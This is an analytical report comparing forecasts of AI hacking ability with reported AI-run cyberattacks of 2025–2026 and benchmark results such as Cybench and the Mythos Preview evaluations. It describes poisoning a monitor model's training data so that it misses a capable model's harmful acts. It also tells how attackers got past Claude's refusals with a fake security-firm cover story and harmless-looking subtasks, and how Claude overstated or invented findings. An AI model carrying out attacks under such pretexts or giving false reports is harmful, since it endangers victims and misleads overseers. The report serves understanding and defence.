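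Sabotage may be easier than theft even at a well-defended lab. The safety researcher pointed out that a company can't limit the data entering its network as tightly as the data leaving it, because training needs so much data. An attacker could plant a hidden flaw in the data used to train a monitor, which is the model that watches a more capable one for misbehaviour. If the capable model then tried to cause harm, the monitor would not catch it. This supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's assumption that rivals can interfere with AI projects, but it makes their remedy look more dangerous, because a saboteur might release the AI that both countries fear.

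Even a company that managed to secure itself against state attackers might gain little time. The researcher gave more than a 20% chance to a scenario in which timelines are short and no company has a crucial secret. In that scenario, the researcher expected American and Chinese competitors to build AGI within a year of the first company. Without strong government intervention, several companies with weaker security would then have AGI too.

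### The case for defenders

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly and AI to help defenders as well as attackers. On this view, a model's score on a hacking test is a poor guide to how much damage people will suffer, because software owners have access to similar models and can use them first.

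The idea has support among security specialists. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes how AI could let many more people look for flaws and free experts for problems that need creativity. Earlier tools did something similar for reverse engineering, which used to be slow manual work. Fortune (2026) reported in February that an Anthropic model had found flaws in open-source software after researchers gave it only the goal and let it choose its methods. An attacker could use the model the same way, but a developer who runs it before releasing a program can remove flaws before anyone exploits them.

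Defenders have much less of an advantage with software that is already in use. In Laine's scenario, code written by AI turns out to be safer than human code, because the models reliably follow standard practice where a person might improvise. But existing code becomes much easier to attack, since an attacker needs only a subscription to a leading model.

Mr Beastly thought Laine had underestimated the effects of the second development. In a comment on the original scenario, he supposed that one advanced chip could find and fix a flaw in ten minutes, so 100,000 chips could deal with a million flaws in 100 minutes. The owners would then have to approve the repairs and restart the affected systems, many of them old machines in banks and shops. If a person spent an hour checking each repair, the million repairs would take 500 people a year of full-time work, so many systems could stay exposed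 for months after AI had found the flaws.

Slow adoption can therefore hurt defenders too. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption is reassuring if criminals and spies adopt AI as slowly as everyone else, but a small criminal group can start using a new tool without formal approval. However, AI may speed up break-ins more than the work of turning access into money or useful intelligence, so damage could grow more slowly than the number of break-ins.

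Specialists have not settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars have debated for decades whether computer networks favour attackers even without AI, and that most appear to think they do. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, the answer will vary from tool to tool, and governments can influence it by funding research that helps defenders. Lawfare considered whether a protective umbrella of AI might one day prevail and called the idea speculative, partly because few countries would want to entrust their security to a handful of American or Chinese companies.

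Lawfare also distinguishes attackers who will take any victim from those who want a particular one. Criminals looking for easy targets benefit most from common software flaws. Spies who want specific information from a well-defended target rely more on deception and stealth. Weight theft is mostly the second kind of attack, so many new zero-days could do great harm to hospitals and small businesses without making a leading lab's weights much easier to steal. A lab could also lose its weights to a bribed administrator even if defenders fixed software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

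### What each side would expect by the end of 2026

Few of these writers said what they expected to see by the end of 2026, but their arguments imply different things.

| View | What it implies by the end of 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking alarms governments first | Officials start to intervene in AI because of hacking, and worry about open models for the same reason | A bioweapons scare prompts the first serious intervention |
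| Labs are far from state-proof security | No leading lab reaches SL5, and the measures that slow research remain unpopular | Independent testers with a state's resources fail to get in |
| States deter each other by sabotage | Governments say which AI projects they would not tolerate, and the projects remain easy to disrupt | A project withstands serious attacks, or rivals do nothing about an obvious bid for dominance |
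| Defenders gain as well | Developers use AI to fix flaws before attackers find them, and damage grows much more slowly than hacking skill | Attackers routinely exploit new flaws before owners can install repairs |

Alexander's forecast has the most time left to come true, since the superhuman hacker in AI 2027 doesn't appear until September 2027. The deterrence theory is the hardest to test, because an absence of sabotage could mean that the threats are working or that nobody takes them seriously.

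Schneier could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will find large numbers of software flaws, so counting those flaws can't settle their disagreement. Better evidence would be how long each flaw stays unfixed after someone finds it, and how much attackers steal in the meantime.

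## Reported cyberattacks run by AI agents from 2025

In 2025, attackers began using AI agents to carry out break-ins as well as to help plan them. The best-known case is an espionage campaign run with Anthropic's model Claude, which Anthropic disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group working for the Chinese state. In 2026, criminals and a lone activist ran similar operations. None of these attackers had to steal a model's weights, because they could use a capable model through an ordinary account or an API key stolen from a customer.

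### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it, banning accounts and warning victims. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successes. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30 breaches, apparently confusing targets with victims.

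The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands by itself. They built a framework around it that split each attack into small jobs, handed the jobs to separate Claude agents and combined the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the attackers got round this by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. Most of the jobs also looked harmless on their own.

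A person began each operation by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested whether it could exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out what each one opened, searched databases and sorted what it found by likely intelligence value. It kept detailed notes, so operators could resume after a break or pass the work to colleagues. Anthropic thinks the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

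Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying to attacking and the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing it.

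These figures leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The framework relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers already use, and most of the custom programming went into connecting Claude to them.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, so Claude saved them less labour than its 80–90% share of the work suggests. Anthropic called these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

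In December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. His preliminary estimate was that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, and he said the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

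### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained most about missing technical evidence. Reports of this kind usually list indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, but Anthropic's had none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without indicators, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies that had information-sharing agreements with it. Outsiders still had no way to check the report. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of the campaigns it reported in September 2026.

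Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic also used the report to recommend AI, which it sells, for cyber defence. But LeCun worked for a competitor that gave its models away, so he had an interest too. Parts of the report are also embarrassing for Anthropic, since the attackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story and Claude then gave them unreliable results.

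The disagreement about novelty is harder to settle. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agreed that the techniques were familiar, and based its claim to novelty on how much of the work Claude had done. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done. Her criticism is stronger, because hackers have automated scanning and password testing for decades and Anthropic gave no figures for how the same attacks would have gone without a language model.

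Anthropic also corrected its description of Claude's speed. The summary first said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so it supports the claim of automation, but it isn't evidence of skill.

Some critics wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model when its owner could watch them. A simple explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives and the group hoped to escape notice. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested instead that the hackers wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. Her theory fits poorly with Graham's testimony that the group spread its work over many accounts and hid its traffic behind a network of its own.

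Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the group. It cited technical evidence from the network that hid the group's traffic, the choice of targets, and working hours that matched Chinese office hours and holidays. The working hours are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. The network evidence is stronger, but Anthropic did not publish the details. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

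Others quickly acknowledged the campaign Anthropic reported but added little evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the more cautious phrase "partially autonomous", but relied on Anthropic's findings. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, also draws on published accounts. The security firm Volexity provided better support in October 2025, when it reported, with indicators, that another suspected Chinese group was using language models. Volexity based this conclusion partly on the pace of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions.

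Anthropic's basic account is therefore credible, but the 80–90% figure and the attribution to China still depend on the company's word.

### Extortion and AI-assisted malware

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described an earlier, simpler case, in which a cybercriminal labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners (Anthropic, 2025). The criminal attacked at least 17 organisations in July, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot*. The criminal threatened to publish victims' files rather than locking them, and demanded up to half a million dollars.

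Klein said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, however, Anthropic wrote that people had still been directing the operation. Both descriptions can be true if Claude did the hands-on work at every stage while the criminal decided what to do next. Under the definitions used here, the case counts as assistance, though Claude did much more than answer questions.

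Either officials or reporters later confused the two campaigns. Defense One (2026) reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March 2026 about a "China-run" extortion operation in August 2025. The victims she listed match those of GTG-2002, whom Anthropic had called a cybercriminal. Anthropic had linked a different group, GTG-1002, to China.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes five malware families with new AI features, three of which attackers had used in real operations. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, created one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, and used it against Ukraine. Once on a victim's computer, PROMPTSTEAL prompts Qwen, an open Chinese model, to write commands for collecting documents and system information, then runs them without checking them. Google said this was the first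 time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

PROMPTSTEAL had limited autonomy because its developers fixed the requests in advance, and the model only turned them into commands that a competent programmer could have written. Another malware family, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software, but its developers had disabled the self-rewriting function and it couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer. Google also found state hackers from China, Iran and North Korea using Gemini for research, deceptive emails and programming. In all of these cases, AI assisted human hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described hackers' gains from AI in the last quarter of 2025 mainly as higher productivity.

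### More attackers and less supervision in 2026

Attackers relied less on human help during 2026. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it found, so they show what some attackers could do rather than what most did.

The most extensive espionage case in the report involves a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that security companies link to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole designs for military drone technology. People still chose each target, but AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer detected it. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise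 their tools, and this process could make that much less effective.

Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters gave their agents more freedom. One of these criminals broke into a software supplier, then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 of its customers' company accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another attack, attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

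A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month using AI access keys stolen from paying customers, and does not clearly fit any of RAND's attacker classes.

In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that they used a system Google calls exploit_agent, which was fast but left noisy traces. The target was in France, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Whether the attack was the first depends on the definition of "fully automated", since Anthropic had already described attacks that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision.

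| Case | Period | Scale | What people still did | Kind of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | July 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Directed the operation | Assistance |
| PROMPTSTEAL, espionage malware | First seen June 2025 | Targets in Ukraine | Wrote the requests in advance | Assistance |
| GTG-1002, espionage | September 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Chose targets and gave four to six key approvals | Autonomy |
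| Russian espionage group | December 2025 to August 2026 | More than 20 targets | Made each targeting decision and refined the workflows | Between assistance and autonomy |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | December 2025 to August 2026 | Over 40 company accounts in one attack | Set goals and demanded ransoms | Autonomy |
| French-speaking activist | Spring 2026 | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Chose the targets | Autonomy |
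| exploit_agent | Reported November 2026 | A target in France | Launched the system | Autonomy |

Two of the limits on GTG-1002 had weakened by 2026. The first was the need to build a framework, which Klein had called the hardest part. Attackers could now download frameworks such as PentAGI for free. The second was the need for people to catch false claims. Some 2026 operators automated part of that checking by having agents test stolen passwords or try an attack on a laboratory copy of the product first. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 that the most dangerous users stood out for how they organised their agents and no longer for technical skill.

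Reports from other companies and governments make it harder to dismiss AI-run attacks as Anthropic's marketing:

- A criminal's team of agents obtained thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).
- The security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns, one of them against Japan with a tool that coordinates 44 agents, as described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).
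- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful and two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- Microsoft linked the same tool, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider in which the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

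The best overall count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports. For 2025, it lists 80 attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. The AI carried out part of the attack in 13 of them, or 16%. From January to 17 November 2026, it did so in 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%. Some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI. Of the 289 cases since 2023, only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, and the AI ran on its own in only 25.

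Autonomy and the number of capable attackers therefore both rose. It is less clear that individual campaigns got bigger, since the extortionist of July 2025 attacked 17 organisations and the activist of 2026 got into 14 or more. Anthropic also warned that autonomy is a poor guide to harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

An attacker's speed matters even when the methods are old, because owners fix their systems slowly. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the December 2025 hearing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers can start exploiting well-known flaws on a large scale in about five days.

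None of these campaigns shows AI outperforming top human teams. The closest came from a group in Changsha, China, that included at least two undergraduates. Their agents searched the software of network security devices for flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That would be impressive for students working by hand, but nobody has compared it with what a top team would find in the same time, or at what cost. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the hacking cases. Real attacks are therefore a poor guide to the limits of AI hacking, which controlled tests measure better.

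### How this compares with the forecasts

AI 2027 was about right on timing. It expected a "good hacker" by late 2025, and GTG-1002 was already using Claude for much of its hacking in September 2025. Dean's forecast is harder to compare with the campaign. He expected the best model of December 2025 to replace one leading expert hacker for a day, with a 95% success rate. Graham estimated that Claude had done the work of ten people, but that work was fairly routine and the operator had to check it. Ten ordinary workers under supervision could easily be less skilled than one leading expert, so the campaign doesn't show that AI was ahead of Dean's forecast.

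The story did not predict who would use this skill or how soon. In it, no AI-run espionage is publicly known before 2027, and no customer gets around Agent-1's training to refuse malicious requests the way GTG-1002 got around Claude's.

Aschenbrenner's security chapter does not consider that China might rent American models to spy on others. He does suggest in passing that AI might hack critical systems by itself and so help alarm Washington. That was closer to what happened, since attackers using AI agents reached critical infrastructure in 2026, though in Switzerland rather than the United States.

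### Renting a model instead of stealing it

In AI 2027, a country that wants the best American AI has to steal the weights. GTG-1002 instead used Claude through accounts on a commercial service. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have stopped it, because a lab at SL5 could still sell access to a spy with a convincing cover story. The relevant defences were Claude's refusals, which failed, and Anthropic's monitoring of its customers, which caught the group after up to two weeks.

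This weakens one possible motive for theft. A state that wants help with hacking doesn't need to risk its spies inside a lab if it can pay to use a capable model or get one free, as APT28 did with Qwen. Keeping the weights from China also protects everyone else less than the scenarios might suggest, because attackers can do damage with a model that never leaves its owner's servers.

But in AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 mainly to speed up its own AI research, and an account couldn't replace the weights for that, even if OpenBrain sold access. A model's owner can monitor what a customer does, limit it and end it, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002 within ten days. Nobody can do that to a thief who has the weights, and the thief can also retrain the model not to refuse. The 2025 campaign therefore differs in kind from the theft in AI 2027, and it is little evidence for or against such a theft happening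 in 2027.

Criminals should have more reason to steal AI models as labs hold back their best ones, and one case from 2026 suggests this is already happening. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking group that had previously extorted hotel-booking companies began targeting AI companies. It tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into handing over the supplier's keys to several companies' models, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

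The group tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Like the thieves in AI 2027, it wanted a model that its owner did not sell. But it wanted money rather than a national lead in AI, and it sought only access to the model, not a copy of its weights. It also looked for a way in through other companies that might have early access, whereas the spies in AI 2027 work inside the lab.

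## Measured hacking skill in 2025 and 2026 against the forecast numbers

In a controlled test, unlike a reported attack, the tester knows which model did the work and how hard the task was. On Cybench, the benchmark Dean started from, the best models had reached the score he forecast for December 2026 by April 2026. It is harder to tell whether they also matched his forecast for hacking horizon, because he defined it for a team of five and later studies timed single experts. The most striking results that spring came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It resembled Agent-2 from AI 2027 in hacking skill but not in AI research skill, though some readers of the scenario took it for Agent-2 arriving a year early.

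### Cybench ran out early

Dean forecast a Cybench score of 80% for December 2025. Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, on 39 of the 40 tasks, up from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most forecasters were much less accurate. In a survey of 421 people, many of whom expected rapid AI progress, the median forecast was 62%. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, guessed that some respondents had ignored the trend in earlier scores and that others had expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

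Dean's forecast was too low, because he allowed ten answers per task, while Anthropic's figure is the average success rate for a single attempt. Anthropic later found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong. In hugobowne's notes on the corrected chart, Opus 4.5 scores 89% on a subset of 35 tasks, a score that Dean's curve does not reach until about May 2026.

| Model | Date | Score on one attempt | Dean's curve at that date |
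|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 82%, later corrected to 89% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | About 84% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | About 88% |

The February score is less certain than the April one. According to AI World, Opus 4.6 originally reached about 100% only when it had 30 attempts, and Anthropic already considered the benchmark saturated. Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten of its trials, and Anthropic wrote that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, so these results don't fully support the Frontier Model Forum's statement that Mythos completed all 40.

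AI therefore reached the score Dean forecast for December 2026 eight to ten months early. If the 35 tasks included the longest one, his method would give Mythos Preview a hacking horizon of at least five hours in April. Anthropic's April results don't include the cost per task, so they can't be checked against his spending limit.

### One expert's hours and a team's hours

METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a task takes people. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied this method to hacking. He found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on six-minute tasks, and that this length was doubling about every five months. Dean's curve was at about 22 minutes by then.

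Peters had taken many of his human times from competitions, which record the fastest team's time rather than a typical expert's. When a reader pointed this out, Peters agreed that it might explain much of why his horizons were so short. The models also had only one attempt at each task, as Peters noted in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025).

In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, published a larger study. It used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Clark reports in *Import AI 452* that Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex did the same on tasks that take 3.1 hours. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

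Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours is a 32-fold increase in about eight months. At the study's own doubling rate, the models would have improved less than threefold in that time. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore probably comes from their measurement methods, and a comparison with Dean also needs to account for differences in method.

A job that takes one expert 3.2 hours might take Dean's team of five 38 minutes if they could divide it perfectly, but would take the full 3.2 hours if every step depended on the one before. The table uses both conversions and gives the date when Dean's forecast reaches each result, assuming steady growth between his published figures.

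| Result | One expert's time | If five people divide the work perfectly | If nobody can divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 38 minutes, forecast for October 2025 | 3.2 hours, forecast for September 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex with a larger budget, February 2026 | 10.5 hours | 2.1 hours, forecast for June 2026 | 10.5 hours, forecast for February 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least 8 hours | 1.6 hours, forecast for April 2026 | 8 hours, forecast for January 2027 |

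The second row comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus normally let models use two million tokens per task. Raising the limit to ten million more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, about the same effect as a year of progress.

The third row is based on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran and described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt.

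If a team can divide the work perfectly, the models were between four months behind Dean's forecast and four months ahead of it. If the work can't be divided at all, they were seven to twelve months ahead. The second range is probably closer to the truth for puzzle-like tasks, because five people can't easily work on one small puzzle at once, although a top team would also be faster than a typical professional.

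Both studies used tasks with known solutions, and Dean divided the times of such tasks by five. Dividing by five again would turn the last column of the table into the middle one and put the models seven to sixteen months behind under the first conversion. Because the factor of five was a guess, the table doesn't show whether Dean's horizon was too low or too high.

Growth rates are easier to compare because a constant conversion factor doesn't affect them. In Dean's forecast, the horizon doubles about every five months in 2025 and every 4.6 months in 2026. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months, so the figure is not very stable. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend. Up to the spring of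 2026, Dean's growth rate looks about right or slightly slow.

The institute was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and without the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon for them. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Cost was not much of an obstacle. At the price Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost between $63 and $313. At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert would cost $800 for eight hours.

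### Attacks on simulated networks

A real break-in requires many steps across several machines, which short puzzles don't test. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system.

Progress on the company network was steady before Mythos. AISI found that with ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which requires no particular skill from the attacker, improved results by up to 59%.

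| Model | Full takeovers of The Last Ones | Full completions of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The first row comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the company network. An earlier AISI paper estimated 14 hours. Five people who divided the 20 hours perfectly would need four hours, a horizon that Dean's forecast reaches only in November 2026. But this is one network, and a horizon requires a 50% chance of success across many tasks.

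The model also started with network access, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. An AI lab's network should be well defended, so these tests are weak evidence about weight theft.

Dean's requirement that the AI cost no more than a person is also harder to meet here. At Anthropic's list price, 100 million tokens cost between $2,500 and $12,500, while 20 hours of a person's work at $100 an hour costs $2,000.

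Later models have continued to improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks, and that its June 2026 successor, Mythos 5, finished 36.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had finished none. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind on shorter tasks. In July, AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, matched the best hacking models released four months before it.

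### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure for finding flaws with the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, beginning with the files Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

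Carlini and colleagues say the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a computer receives data over the internet, it can report which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start about two billion bytes out of place, which made the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

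A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that years of automated testing had missed, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into an attack. The model also found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers from one another, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

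The improvement in building exploits was larger. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic says that nearly all of the successes used the same two flaws, and that the test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

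Anthropic checked the findings with a tool that detects memory errors automatically and hired security contractors to review reports by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reviews. Anthropic withheld details of unrepaired flaws but published digital fingerprints of some reports, so that outsiders can later confirm it had those reports in April.

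### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to companies and open-source developers who would use it to secure important software, and promised $100 million in usage credits under the programme, called Project Glasswing. OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

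By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic's own scan of open-source software gives the best evidence of the model's accuracy. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) real. They confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical, which is 62.4% of the reports they examined and 69% of the real flaws, so the model's severity ratings looked less reliable than in April's smaller sample.

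Repairs came much more slowly. By then, Anthropic had told developers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to write fixes. *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies checking and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck. Mr Beastly had anticipated this problem in his objection to Laine's scenario.

### Doubts about the findings

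An early complaint was that Anthropic had published its successes and left out its failures. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often the model raised a false alarm. The May figures largely supply that rate for the reports that reviewers have checked, but they are a weaker guide to the rest because Anthropic sent the most serious-looking reports for review first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* counted 21,119 candidate flaws that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed as of 22 May.

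Other critics doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than searching a whole program for it, so this result doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws on their own.

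Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, are stronger evidence for the critics. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concluded that earlier AIs were already very good at finding flaws and had left little in curl for Mythos to find.

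Higher spending may explain part of the wider rise in flaws discovered. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly reported serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing paid for far more searching in those months, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The evidence on building exploits is clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal in some earlier comparisons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, for example, reported success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some of these comparisons used an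 early version of Mythos, and that several of the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, one of the harder new tests. Anthropic says the benchmark's creators then checked the transcripts and verified the results. These results don't show that AI had overtaken the best human teams, because no such team attempted the same tasks on the same budget. Mozilla came closest to making that comparison. It judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

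### Was Mythos Preview an early Agent-2?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain tests Agent-2 in January 2027 and China steals it in February, nine or ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview resembles Agent-2 more closely in some traits than in others.

| Trait | In AI 2027 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking as a by-product of coding | Agent-1, late 2025 | Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack | Yes, but with Agent-1 |
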